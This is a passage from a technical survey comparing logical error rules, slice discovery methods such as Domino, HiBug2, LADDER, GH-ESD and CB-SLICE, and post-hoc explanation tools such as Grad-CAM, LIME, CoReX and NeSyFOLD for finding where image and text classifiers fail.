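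The test sets are small. About 15% of the roughly 415 cobalt test days were spikes, so the gain in recall means detecting around a dozen more spikes. Lee and colleagues also compared the rules only with single networks. A simple vote among the networks might have gained as much, since much of the improvement seems to come from having several models. When they removed the other convolutional networks from the conditions for one cobalt model, recall fell by 19%. Removing the recurrent networks, which process a series one step at a time, made little difference.

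### Images with labels at two levels

Kricheli and colleagues studied images that each have a fine label, such as "T-14", and a coarse one, such as "tank". They used 9,444 photographs of military vehicles, along with photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and 36 OpenImages classes. The error rules' conditions were based on the main model's label at the other level, the predictions of a weaker second model, and the outputs of binary classifiers for single classes.

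They compared their algorithm with Xi and colleagues' algorithm and with a neural network trained to predict from the image whether the main model was wrong. The table gives balanced accuracy, followed by F1 for finding errors.

| Data | Neural error detector | Rules with recall limit | Rules with F1 objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 80.1% / 80.2% | 83.5% / 82.6% | 84.1% / 83.2% |
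| ImageNet, 50 classes | 72.9% / 69.0% | 80.9% / 72.8% | 84.3% / 77.8% |
| OpenImages, 36 classes | 64.8% / 63.7% | 59.9% / 46.5% | 66.6% / 65.8% |

The F1 objective did best on all three datasets, although its lead over the older algorithm on military vehicles was under one point. The comparison with the neural detector is less informative because the rules could use the outputs of several other models, while the neural detector had only the image. The extra models may explain the difference, and a network given the same outputs would have been a fairer baseline.

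Some of the learned rules also work as constraints between classes. For example, a T-14 is a tank, so "T-14" is an error if the coarse label is "self-propelled artillery". Kricheli and colleagues didn't tell the learner which fine classes belong to which coarse ones, but it still recovered most of these constraints. When they replaced the labels of some fine classes with wrong ones, recovery worsened gradually.

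This is a useful check that the rules make sense, but it may not be the easiest way to find a hierarchy. The training images have labels at both levels, so if the labels are clean, developers could count which pairs occur together. The rule learner can also miss a constraint that the model never violates, because there are no errors to learn it from.

### Retraining with the recovered constraints

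Kricheli and colleagues then used the constraints to retrain the image classifiers with a *logic tensor network*, a method for turning logical statements into a training objective (*Logic Tensor Networks*, 2020). In ordinary logic, a statement is either true or false. A small change to a network's weights usually leaves that value unchanged, so the value doesn't show how to adjust the weights. A logic tensor network instead gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Neural networks supply the values for basic statements such as "this is a T-14".

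One constraint might be that no image shows both a T-14 and self-propelled artillery. In one common version of fuzzy logic, "and" multiplies two values and "not" subtracts a value from 1. If the network gives an image 0.8 for "T-14" and 0.7 for "self-propelled artillery", the constraint has a truth value of 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. If the second value is only 0.1, the truth value rises to 0.92.

The constraint should hold for every image, so the method combines the values u₁ to uₙ for n images. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the usual formula for "for all":

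truth = 1 − ( (1/n) × Σ (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ )^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the plain average. A higher p gives more weight to the worst violations. For the two images above, p = 1 gives 0.68 and p = 2 gives 0.60.

Training then minimises a combined loss, for instance

loss = classification loss + λ × (1 − truth of the constraints)

where λ determines how much the constraints matter. The second term penalises contradictory predictions, while the labelled examples help the network learn which of the two to give up.

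| Data | Fine accuracy | Coarse accuracy | Contradictory predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 54.4% → 62.4% | 77.2% → 82.2% | 126 → 87 of 1,621 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 85.8% → 86.3% | 93.5% → 93.6% | 25 → 22 of 2,100 |
| OpenImages, 36 classes | 57.7% → 60.1% | 90.2% → 91.2% | 362 → 208 of 12,002 |

The gain is large on military vehicles, but on the ImageNet classes it is 11 more correct fine labels and one more correct coarse label, which could be chance. Kricheli and colleagues do not report retraining a model with the true hierarchy, which would have shown how much the imperfect constraints reduced the gain. They also do not report retraining one for the same time without constraints, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

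Using a rule this way gives up the advantages of leaving the classifier unchanged. In *Metacognitive AI*, Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction, reserving the term "metacognitive" for systems that reason about their own processes and excluding methods that only add logic to the loss. They count error detection and correction rules as metacognitive because the rules describe when a trained model fails.

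### Several detectors in bad weather

Later experiments tested the rules on images unlike the training data. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) used a drone simulator to render a city from above in rain, snow, fog, dust, falling maple leaves and clear weather. They trained one object detector for each kind of weather and tested all six on mixtures. The rules' conditions included whether the colours inside a box were green and whether a pedestrian's box overlapped a vehicle's.

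The rules helped the clear-weather detector most. On the first test set, its precision rose from 35% to 62% while its recall fell from 27% to 25%. These figures imply that the rules removed nearly half of its boxes and that well over 90% of the removed boxes were wrong. For the snow and dust detectors, precision rose by two or three points and recall fell by one to five. The rules changed nothing for the other three detectors on any test set.

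Withdrawing labels cannot recover objects that a detector missed or mislabelled, so *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) combines all six detectors. Each detector's own error rules are applied first. A program then decides, for each detector and class, whether to accept the remaining predictions, which makes 24 decisions for six detectors and four classes. It tries to assign as many labels as possible while keeping conflicts, where one object receives two classes, below a set limit. The paper calls this abduction, which means finding the assumptions that best explain the observations. If an object still has two possible labels, the most confident detector's label is kept.

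Averaged over 15 test sets, F1 was 13.6% higher than the best single detector's. It rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on one set and from 0.18 to 0.21 on the hardest. A majority vote did much worse, scoring 0.26 and 0.05 on the same two sets.

In a follow-up study, the abduction method did not beat the simplest form of voting. Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, used newer detectors and four ways of counting votes. The simplest, which takes the most common label among the detectors that found the object, had an average F1 of 0.636, compared with 0.632 for the exact version of the abduction method. Two stricter ways of voting scored only 0.46, so the poor result for voting in 2025 may partly reflect how the group counted votes.

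Abduction did better than voting in a simulated attack that made three of the six detectors give the same wrong label to an object. When the attack affected 90% of objects, F1 was 0.42 for abduction and 0.35 for the best voting method.

The 2026 study also replaced the hand-written conditions with learned ones. For each detector and class, the program summarises the training detections as three typical points in the network's internal representation. A second model uses a new detection's distances from all these points to estimate the probability that its label is wrong, and the rule applies when this probability exceeds a threshold. The final F1 was within 0.002 of the result with hand-written conditions, although the two sets of rules flagged largely different detections. On one test set, both sets flagged only 4.7% of the detections flagged by either.

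These learned conditions save work and need no knowledge of the scene, but they do not describe a slice. "Error probability above 0.7" may be a good reason to withdraw a label, but developers cannot use it to decide what new training images to collect.

Both studies also used information that a deployed system would not have. In 2025 the group matched the detectors' boxes to the true objects before combining them. In 2026 it first removed boxes that matched no real object, and it left automating this step to future work. The reported scores are therefore probably higher than a drone would achieve in flight.

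### Which rules work at run time

Error rules have practical advantages over retraining. They need only the model's outputs, so developers can use them with a model whose weights they cannot access. Developers can also restore the old behaviour exactly by removing a rule. A detection rule affects only the class it names, so it cannot cause the forgetting that can result from retraining. But it changes nothing outside its coverage, whereas the Vienna group's retrained detectors also seem to have improved on vehicles that the rules did not describe.

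The main restriction is that the system must be able to check every condition without knowing the true label:

| Condition | Can a deployed system check it? |
|---|---|
| The model predicts both "toyota" and "us" | Yes |
| A second model predicts another class | Yes, at the cost of running that model |
| The GPS track is faster than any walk in the training data | Yes |
| A pedestrian's box overlaps a vehicle's | Yes, from the predicted boxes |
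| A pedestrian is outside the street | Only with a map of which pixels show the street |
| The object is a utility bike facing north | Only if another model supplies the type and direction |
| The box matches no real object | No |

Most of the Vienna rules fail this test. The Super-CLEVR generator recorded each vehicle's type and direction, but a camera does not. The group also learned the rules for "urban bicycle" from scenes known to contain urban bicycles. A run-time rule has to start from the predicted class, here "sports bicycle".

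Suppose the nine-class detector labels all 1,070 sports bicycles correctly but also labels the roughly 214 utility bikes it misses as "sports bicycle". Its precision for "sports bicycle" is then about 83%. Suppose also that a tagging model recognises 90% of these utility bikes but mistakes 10% of the sports bicycles for utility bikes. A rule that withdraws "sports bicycle" whenever the tag is "utility bike" covers about 300 predictions, of which 64% are wrong. The rule raises precision to 98% but lowers recall for sports bicycles from 100% to 90%.

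Relabelling the 300 as "urban bicycle" would correct about 193 labels and introduce 107 errors. The net gain comes mostly from the tagging model. If that model were accurate enough to make the rule reliable, developers could take the class directly from its tag, since every utility bike is an urban bicycle. The rule would still show when the tagging model is worth running. For rules of this kind, retraining on matching images is usually more natural, because developers then need the attributes only while they prepare the data.

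Once a rule is in use, developers can measure its coverage continuously, because that requires no true labels. A sudden change in coverage is a sign that the inputs have changed. The rule's error rate is harder to track, because developers have to periodically label a sample of the withdrawn predictions and compare the share that were wrong with the error rate of the class as a whole.

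## Comparison with slice discovery that does not learn logical rules

Most slice discovery methods do not learn logical rules. Depending on the method, they return a combination of attributes, a group of similar images, or a sentence about when the model fails.

### Searching a table of attributes

If every input already has recorded attributes, a program can search combinations of those attributes directly. Collevati and colleagues summarise three methods that do this. Chung and colleagues' Slice Finder trains a decision tree or searches a lattice in which each step adds one condition. SliceLine finds the problematic slices exactly without checking every combination, because it calculates upper bounds that rule many out. Premise searches heuristically for combinations of features that account for text classifiers' systematic errors.

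The result is already a simple rule. In the income example, the slice of people with a doctorate is the same as:

`hard(X) :- education(X,doctorate).`

A combination of three attributes amounts to a rule with three conditions in its body, so if each input is a single row in a table, the results of these methods are about as readable as those of an ILP system. The Vienna experiments could also have included them, since FOLD-R++ read the same scenes from a table. But someone has to supply the attributes, and relations between objects are as awkward to fit into columns as they were for FOLD-R++.

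### Clustering in a network's internal representation

Photographs usually come without recorded attributes. Some researchers therefore looked for slices in *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a network computes from each image, which tend to be close together for similar images. Spotlight (2021) searches the model's final hidden layer for a connected region where the model does badly. Domino, the 2022 method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, works in three steps:

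1. **Embed.** CLIP turns each image into an embedding z. It places texts in the same space, so an image lies close to the words that describe it.
2. **Slice.** A mixture model divides the images into groups, using each image's embedding, its true label y and the classifier's prediction ŷ.
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and returns the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

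In the second step, Domino chooses the groups S₁ to Sₖ that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × [ P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ) ]^γ

With γ = 0, labels and predictions have no influence, so the images in a group look alike. A high γ favours groups of images with the same kind of mistake, such as urban bicycles that the classifier labelled "sports bicycle", even if the images look different.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with known slices in photographs, medical images and brain recordings. It identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. They measured success by *precision at 10*, the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice that belong to the known slice.

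For trained classifiers on photographs, precision at 10 was nearly 15 points lower with the classifier's own embeddings than with CLIP's. A classifier that confuses utility bikes with mountain bikes probably gives them similar embeddings, which makes the two hard to separate.

A baseline that only sorted images by true label and prediction beat Domino's mixture model when the classifier had learned to rely on a correlated feature. Such sorting may be enough in these cases because, for example, most of the collapsed lungs missed by a network that relies on chest drains have no drain.

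### HiBug2: listing the combinations

In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) object that clusters often mix several attributes and that the clusters' descriptions can be meaningless, such as "a photo of setup by banana". Their method tags the images before searching for slices. GPT proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, partly by comparing pairs of images. It then gives every image one tag per attribute, for example "background clutter: high".

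HiBug2's search starts with single tags and adds one at a time. Adding a tag can raise or lower accuracy, but it can never increase the number of matching images. If only eight images show utility bikes facing north, at most eight can show yellow utility bikes facing north. HiBug2 therefore drops every combination with fewer than ten images, along with all the more specific combinations that include it. For combinations of four attributes, the search was about 510 times faster than checking each combination separately.

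HiBug2 reports a combination as an error slice if the model's score on it is roughly 20 points or more below its overall score. On photographs of five kinds of bear, it found 1,086 error slices for one classifier. For the smallest of four pose estimation models, which locate the joints of a person's body, it found 11,357. Many of these must overlap, and some are probably due to chance. If a classifier is 78% accurate, a random group of ten images has about a 5% chance of scoring 50% or less, which is far enough below 78% to count as an error slice. The search sets a minimum slice size but does not test for significance, so the checks on chance findings described earlier are just as necessary here.

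Chen and colleagues expect occasional tagging errors to have little effect, because a few wrong tags rarely change a slice's average. That is reasonable for common slices, but the earlier calculation with random tagging errors showed that the effect can be large for rare ones.

HiBug2 also predicts error slices that the validation set may not contain. One method replaces a tag in a known error slice with the most similar tag for the same attribute. The other asks GPT which combinations of tags are likely to be difficult, without giving it any information about the model. Performance was 8–65% lower than overall on slices predicted by the first method and 18–27% lower on those predicted by the second. Knowing what makes images difficult therefore helps predict error slices, even before anyone looks at the model's errors.

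In the repair experiment, Chen and colleagues selected new training images from the worst slices and tested the models on held-out data. They compared the results with those from HiBug, their earlier method, and from the same number of randomly selected images. The scores are averages over five runs.

| | Classification (accuracy) | Pose estimation (average precision) | Object detection (mean average precision) |
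|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 78.0% | 82.2% | 65.1% |
| Random images | 81.7% | 82.9% | 65.5% |
| HiBug | 83.2% | 83.1% | 67.3% |
| HiBug2 | 83.9% | 83.9% | 68.3% |

Random images alone gave 3.7 of the 5.9 points gained in classification but only 0.4 of the 3.2 gained in object detection, so choosing the right images mattered much more in detection. The Vienna repairs have no such control, so it is unclear which of these two cases they resemble.

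### LADDER: hypotheses from captions and reports

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed et al., 2024) starts from text such as image captions or radiology reports. For each class, it subtracts the average embedding of the images the classifier got wrong from the average for those it got right. It retrieves the sentences closest to this difference, which should describe what the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack. A language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) turns these sentences into hypotheses, for example that the classifier relies on chest drains. LADDER then scores each image for each hypothesized attribute and checks whether the error rate is higher among images with low scores.

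Logically, such a slice is a negated condition, like "collapsed lung, not chest drain", but membership depends on a similarity score, which is less exact than a recorded fact. On chest X-rays, accuracy for collapsed lungs was about 98% where LADDER detected a drain and 31% where it did not. In the repair experiment, accuracy on patients without drains was 60.3% before repair. If the 31% and 60.3% figures describe the same classifier, the images with low similarity scores were not quite the same group as the patients without drains.

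LADDER repairs a classifier by retraining its last layer once for each hypothesis, on data balanced for that hypothesis's attribute. It then classifies each new image with the version whose hypothesis has the highest similarity score. The table compares LADDER's worst-group accuracy with that of DFR, which also retrains only the last layer but needs true group labels.

| Data | Before repair | DFR | LADDER |
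|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (land and water birds) | 69.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 62.2% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| NIH (collapsed lungs) | 60.3% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| RSNA (breast cancer) | 69.8% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| VinDr (breast abnormalities) | 45.6% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

The gains on medical images are notable because the Vienna group conceded that scene graphs may be hard to build for such images. However, LADDER depends on good text. Real radiology reports worked better than model-written descriptions, and Ghosh and colleagues say that suitable models are lacking for mammograms.

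LADDER can also find some relations. In a synthetic test, every image in one class had a yellow box to the left of a red one, and LADDER used captions that mentioned this arrangement to identify that the classifier relied on it.

### GH-ESD: testing sentences on single objects

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, present a method for object detection, which they first posted as SliceLens. They argue that detectors often fail because of an object's surroundings, as with a bicycle partly hidden by a person, and that a list of separate tags does not capture this well. The method has three steps:

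1. **Propose.** A language model lists situations that are likely to be difficult, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model also describes objects in a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring details into further hypotheses.
2. **Match.** For each object, the vision-language model receives the hypothesis and the object's location. The matching score is e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no".
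3. **Verify.** The program keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the matching score rises.

In its last step, GH-ESD sorts the objects by score, fits a straight line within a sliding window, and requires the steepest slope to exceed 0.2. This could be a weak test if the windows are small. In a window of five objects with scores evenly spaced from 0.90 to 0.98, a single error on the last object gives a slope of 10. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which seems safer. It did about equally well (an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.77) and remained stable after a correction for multiple tests.

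The group also built a benchmark, GESD, from about 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three researchers studied the errors of five models and defined 42 slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking the objects in these slices. The group then replaced all predictions outside the slices with the right answers. This makes scoring cleaner, but it also makes the task easier than in practice, where a method has to deal with errors that fit no pattern.

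On the detection part, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. Giving HiBug2 the same language model as GH-ESD did not change its score. GH-ESD returned 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations. A language model judged 74% of the hypotheses relevant to a true slice, compared with 36% of the combinations. The same model had helped write the hypotheses, so it may have favoured them.

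Most of the useful hypotheses came from general knowledge. Hypotheses based on the task description alone scored 0.62, and those based on the images scored 0.21.

In the repair experiment, the group trained a detector further while giving more weight to images that matched the slice "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Mean average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary training on all bicycle images. The comparison does not separate the effect of the slice from that of the reweighting, since giving extra weight to any difficult bicycle images might also have helped.

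### CB-SLICE: errors in named concepts

*CB-SLICE* applies to concept bottleneck models, which predict the class from named concepts. It looks for the concepts that would most change the predicted class if altered. It then groups the misclassified images by the network's confidence in these concepts and describes each group by the concepts that distinguish it.

One test used pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 3, where the network identifies each digit and then predicts the sum. In one slice, the network mistook a 3 on the right for a 2 and so predicted 5 instead of 6. Another slice contained pairs of 1s that the network identified correctly but summed wrongly. In training, 90% of pairs of 1s were red, but the pairs in this slice were not. The first slice calls for more varied images of the digit 3, and the second for more pairs of 1s that are not red. A rule learner given only the true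 facts about each image could not tell these two causes apart, though developers could also give it the network's predicted concepts.

The table gives results for models that learned concepts and classes together. The first number is precision at 10, and the second is the share of the whole discovered slice that belongs to the known one.

| Data | Spotlight | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
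| Waterbirds | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| CelebA | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| Digit sums | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.41 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

CB-SLICE groups only the errors, which probably helps its scores but leaves each slice without an error rate. For example, the network classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so "landbird on water" also describes many successes. CB-SLICE also needs concept labels and a suitable type of model, and its usefulness for repairing a classifier is still untested.

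### Why the published scores are hard to compare

Zhang and colleagues report a precision at 10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, but it was between 0.53 and 0.72 in the *CB-SLICE* experiments. Part of the difference may come from the validation data. Bird type and background are uncorrelated in Waterbirds' official validation set, whereas *CB-SLICE* draws its validation images from the training set, where few birds appear against unusual backgrounds. The Vienna group's balanced validation sets also make slices easier to find.

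Rankings can also differ between studies. Ghosh and colleagues found that LADDER beat Domino throughout, while Zhang and colleagues measured 0.86 for LADDER on Waterbirds, below Domino's 1.00. Each group found that its own method performed best overall.

Better discovery also does not guarantee better repair. When Zhang and colleagues repaired Waterbirds classifiers with slices from four methods, worst-group accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 90.4%, a difference within the variation between runs. On CelebA, Domino and a method called Facts both had a precision at 10 of 0.90, but worst-group accuracy after repair was 82.7% with Domino and 60.0% with Facts.

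### Beyond image classifiers

For text, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, had people help define the slice. A program picks an example, a person says whether it belongs, and the program updates its definition of the slice. The group tested this on online comments, using Llama 3.1's internal representations. Choosing the comments whose membership was least certain worked better than choosing at random. For comments that readers disagreed with, the best version recognised members of the slice with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, about 2% of those available.

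Groups of comments with typical words, such as those about Christians, were easier to learn than groups defined by readers' reactions. The accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how common the slice is. If a fifth of the comments belonged to it, a program that always predicted "no" would be 80% accurate. The method also produces a classifier for the slice but no description of it in words.

Text-to-image models have no fixed set of inputs to search, so *FailureAtlas* (2025) explores their failures by writing new prompts. This allows it to vary one attribute at a time, as developers can with a scene generator. However, generating images is slow, and the number of possible prompts is vast.

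### What a logical format adds

Collevati and colleagues argue that methods such as Domino are not interpretable, whereas people can read and edit logical rules and use them directly to specify new training data. This contrast is fair for Spotlight and partly fair for Domino, whose phrases describe a cluster without defining it, but it does not hold for HiBug2. The combination "type: utility bike, direction: north" is as easy to read, check and edit as the corresponding rule, and Chen and colleagues used such combinations to select training data.

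Logical rules still have some advantages over HiBug2's combinations. A rule can exclude values, as in "not large", and can use general knowledge, such as the fact that utility bikes are two-wheelers. An ILP system also chooses a small set of rules that work well together. FastLAS described the failures on urban bicycles with four rules, whereas a full list of combinations could have contained hundreds. But developers could get a similar benefit by running a selection algorithm on HiBug2's list.

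Relations ought to be the strongest argument for logic, but the Vienna experiments did not include any, while GH-ESD handles them in ordinary language. The hidden bicycle could be a logical rule too:

`hard(V0) :- contains(V0,V1), contains(V0,V2), bicycle(V1), person(V2), partly_hides(V2,V1).`

This works only if someone has put `partly_hides` in the vocabulary. Another GH-ESD hypothesis concerns dumpsters that look like trucks, a condition few people would think to include beforehand. A hypothesis written as a sentence needs no fixed vocabulary, but a model has to judge whether it applies. Once the facts are known, a rule can be applied exactly, although for photographs the facts usually come from a similar model. The rule's advantage is that developers can check each fact separately and see which one was wrong.

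### The comparison that is missing

The Vienna group declined to compare its method's performance with that of other methods because they produce no symbolic rules, but researchers can compare methods whose outputs differ in format. The *CB-SLICE* experiments scored clusters, attribute combinations and concepts by the same measures, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared repairs from methods with different kinds of output. A rule also selects a set of images, so researchers can easily count how many of them belong to a planted slice.

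A fair comparison would give every method the same information. On Super-CLEVR, the rule "utility bike, north" selects only scenes with utility bikes because the facts record the vehicle type, while Domino would have to find those bikes from pixels. A test of the rule learners would therefore give the same facts to FOLD-R++, SliceLine and HiBug2's search. A separate test could give only the images to each complete system, including any tagging model, and measure how well the repaired classifier performs on new data.

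### Choosing a method

Until someone runs such tests, the choice depends mainly on what developers already have.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attributes, one row per input | Table search, such as SliceLine | Misses causes that nobody recorded |
| Photographs without attributes, and a pool of further images | HiBug2 | Long lists that need a check for chance findings |
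| Images with captions or medical reports | LADDER | Slice membership depends on a similarity score |
| Detector errors that depend on an object's surroundings | GH-ESD | Relies on a vision-language model's judgement |
| Concept labels, and freedom to choose the type of model | CB-SLICE | Gives no error rate for a slice |
| Text, and people who can recognise the failure | Active slice discovery | Gives no description of the slice |
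| Complete scene records, and a likely need for exclusions or relations | ILP | No measured advantage yet over a table search |

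## How failure rules differ from post-hoc explanations

Most post-hoc explanation methods address why a trained model produced a particular output, such as why a detector labeled a north-facing utility bike "sports bicycle". Failure rules instead describe the kinds of inputs on which the model's errors are concentrated.

### One bike, three results

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to an output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute one for convolutional networks. These networks contain *filters*, which scan the image for visual patterns. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern appears at each place. Let Aₖ(i,j) be the value of map k at place (i,j), Z the number of places in the grid, and y the network's score for "sports bicycle". The importance of filter k is

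αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j), summed over all places

The derivative ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j) measures how quickly the score rises as that value increases. The heat at each place is then

heat(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i,j))

Suppose one filter has a value of 4 at the handlebars and an importance of 0.5, while another has a value of 3 at a luggage rack and an importance of −0.4. The heat at the handlebars is 2. The sum at the rack is −1.2, which is set to 0, so the rack stays blank even though it lowered the score for "sports bicycle". The developer can compute a second map for "urban bicycle" to see whether the rack supports that class.

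LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, uses a *local surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the network only for inputs similar to this one. It divides the picture into regions, hides different combinations of them and records the network's output each time. It then fits

probability of "sports bicycle" ≈ b + Σ wᵢzᵢ

where b is a constant, zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and versions closer to the original picture count for more. If the handlebars have a weight of 0.3, showing them raises the estimated probability by about 30 percentage points.

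A failure rule such as "utility bike, north" places this bike in a group that the detector often gets wrong, but the rule contains no information about handlebars.

### Outputs and errors

Grad-CAM and LIME explain an output whether it is right or wrong, so they don't need true labels. If the heat map for a misclassified utility bike highlights the handlebars, that map alone may not reveal what went wrong, because the map for a correctly labelled mountain bike might highlight them too. A rule learner compares many inputs and needs true labels to separate failures from successes.

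A heat map explains a predicted label, but some errors produce no label, such as when a detector draws no box around a car. Kim and colleagues could still count the missed car as an error and look for rules that describe such scenes. They also point out that a person has to work out what a heat map's highlighted pixels represent, whereas their rules already refer to properties such as a car's model or distance.

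Heat maps have an advantage over failure rules when a network is right for the wrong reason. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, mention a network that recognised a horse by the copyright text in the photograph. If all the horse photographs in the validation set have that text, the network may make no errors on them, leaving a rule learner no failures to learn from. A heat map that highlights the text would reveal the problem.

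People can also combine explanations of single images to study a population. Finzel and colleagues describe an earlier method that groups similar heat maps to find the different ways a network reaches its decisions. But a person still has to describe each group before anyone can collect matching images. A failure rule can go directly into a scenario program or a search of tagged photographs.

### CoReX: rules for the network's outputs

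The contrast is less sharp for explanation methods that produce logical rules. Finzel and colleagues built one called CoReX, which works as follows:

1. **Trace the output back.** CoReX divides the output score among the units of earlier layers according to their contributions. The relevance of unit i is Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ) × Rⱼ. Here aᵢ is the unit's activation, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and h runs over all units in the same layer as i.
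2. **Choose concepts.** It treats each filter in the last convolutional layer as one concept and keeps the most relevant ones. People can name a filter by looking at the images in which it matters most.
3. **Add relations.** It outlines each concept's region in the image and records facts such as "right of" or "above".
4. **Learn rules.** An ILP system looks for rules that separate the images the network assigned to a class from those it did not.

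For teapots and vases, one resulting rule is:

`is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A,spout), pos(A,handle)).`

The rule means that the network classifies an image as a teapot if the spout is to the right of the handle and both parts count in favour of "teapot". It applies only to teapots that point right, so CoReX needs other rules for other teapots.

The choice of examples is the main difference from slice discovery. In one test, a network classified 400 photographs of faces as female or male. This table shows how the two approaches would divide them when learning rules for "female":

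| | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoReX | 215 photographs labelled "female" by the network (179 correctly) | 185 labelled "male" (164 correctly) |
| Failure rules | 21 women labelled "male" | 179 women labelled "female" |

CoReX has to explain both the network's correct and incorrect outputs, so it doesn't separate them. Its rules might show that the network associates smiling with women, but not whether that association leads to errors.

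CoReX can also explain a single mistake by checking which conditions of a rule the image failed to meet. For the utility bike, it might find that a concept the network normally needs for "urban bicycle" was not among the most relevant ones. A failure rule cannot show this because it contains no facts about the network's filters.

### NeSyFOLD: rules that replace the last layers

Padalkar and colleagues also turn filters into facts, but they use the resulting rules to make predictions. For each image, their system NeSyFOLD reduces a filter's feature map to one number, its overall strength. The filter counts as active if this number is above

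threshold = 0.6 × (mean strength) + 0.7 × (standard deviation)

with both values taken from the training images. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules that derive the class from the active and inactive filters. A rule might classify a room as a bathroom if the filter for bathtubs is active, the filter for beds is not, and no exception applies. These rules replace every layer after the last convolutional one.

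To name a filter, NeSyFOLD takes the ten images that activate it most strongly and checks which labelled objects occupy the region it responds to. Some filters respond to several things and get names such as "cabinets1 door1". A rule condition based on such a filter can therefore be harder to interpret than "north" in a failure rule.

### Testing imitation and testing failure

The usual test for a rule set that imitates a network is *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the two give the same output:

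fidelity = (number of matching outputs) / (number of inputs)

True labels play no part in this calculation. These are the results for NeSyFOLD with ordinary training:

| Images | Classes | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms and bedrooms | 2 | 97% | 92% | 93% |
| The same, with kitchens | 3 | 94% | 84% | 85% |
| Five kinds of room | 5 | 85% | 64% | 67% |
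| Ten kinds of room | 10 | 70% | 42% | 46% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98% | 75% | 75% |

Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to information lost when each filter is treated as either active or inactive. Training the network to rely on fewer filters raised fidelity to 85% for traffic signs, but only to 49% for ten kinds of room.

Even rules with high fidelity to a network can be misleading about its failures. With two classes, the network and the rules disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. For bathrooms and bedrooms, the network is wrong on about 3% of images, the rules are wrong on about 8%, and the two disagree on about 7%, so both are wrong on about (3 + 8 − 7) / 2 = 2%. The rules therefore reproduce roughly two thirds of the network's errors, but about three quarters of the rules' own errors are ones that the network does not make.

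CoReX had a fidelity of at least 98.6% in every test. For the 400 faces it was 99.75%, so the rules matched the network on all but one photograph and reproduced at least 56 of its 57 errors. However, Finzel and colleagues appear to have measured fidelity on the same images they used to learn the rules. Their main ILP system, Aleph, also keeps any example it cannot generalise as a separate fact, which makes a close match easier. Fidelity on new images would be stronger evidence.

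They also intervened on the network itself. They first switched off the filters that CoReX had judged irrelevant, then also switched off those that appeared in its rules, and compared the network's F1 scores:

| Images | Irrelevant filters off | Rule filters also off |
|---|---|---|
| Faces with normal or swapped features, training set | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Faces with normal or swapped features, test set | 0.992 | 0.669 |
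| Female and male faces, test set | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots and vases, training set | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Healthy and cancerous tissue, test set | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The large drops for normal and swapped faces are good evidence that the network uses those filters. For teapots, the network evidently did not need them. The test would be more informative if it also switched off an equal number of relevant filters that are not in the rules. The test also cannot confirm the relations in the rules, because switching off the filter for spouts removes the spout instead of moving it to the other side of the handle.

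People test a failure rule by checking whether the classifier does worse on new inputs that match it, and whether repair reduces those errors. Neither test requires the rule to imitate the classifier. A rule can identify new inputs on which the classifier often fails without containing any information about how it reaches its decisions, and a rule set that closely imitates the classifier may not identify a weakness.

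### The objection that failure rules are also post hoc

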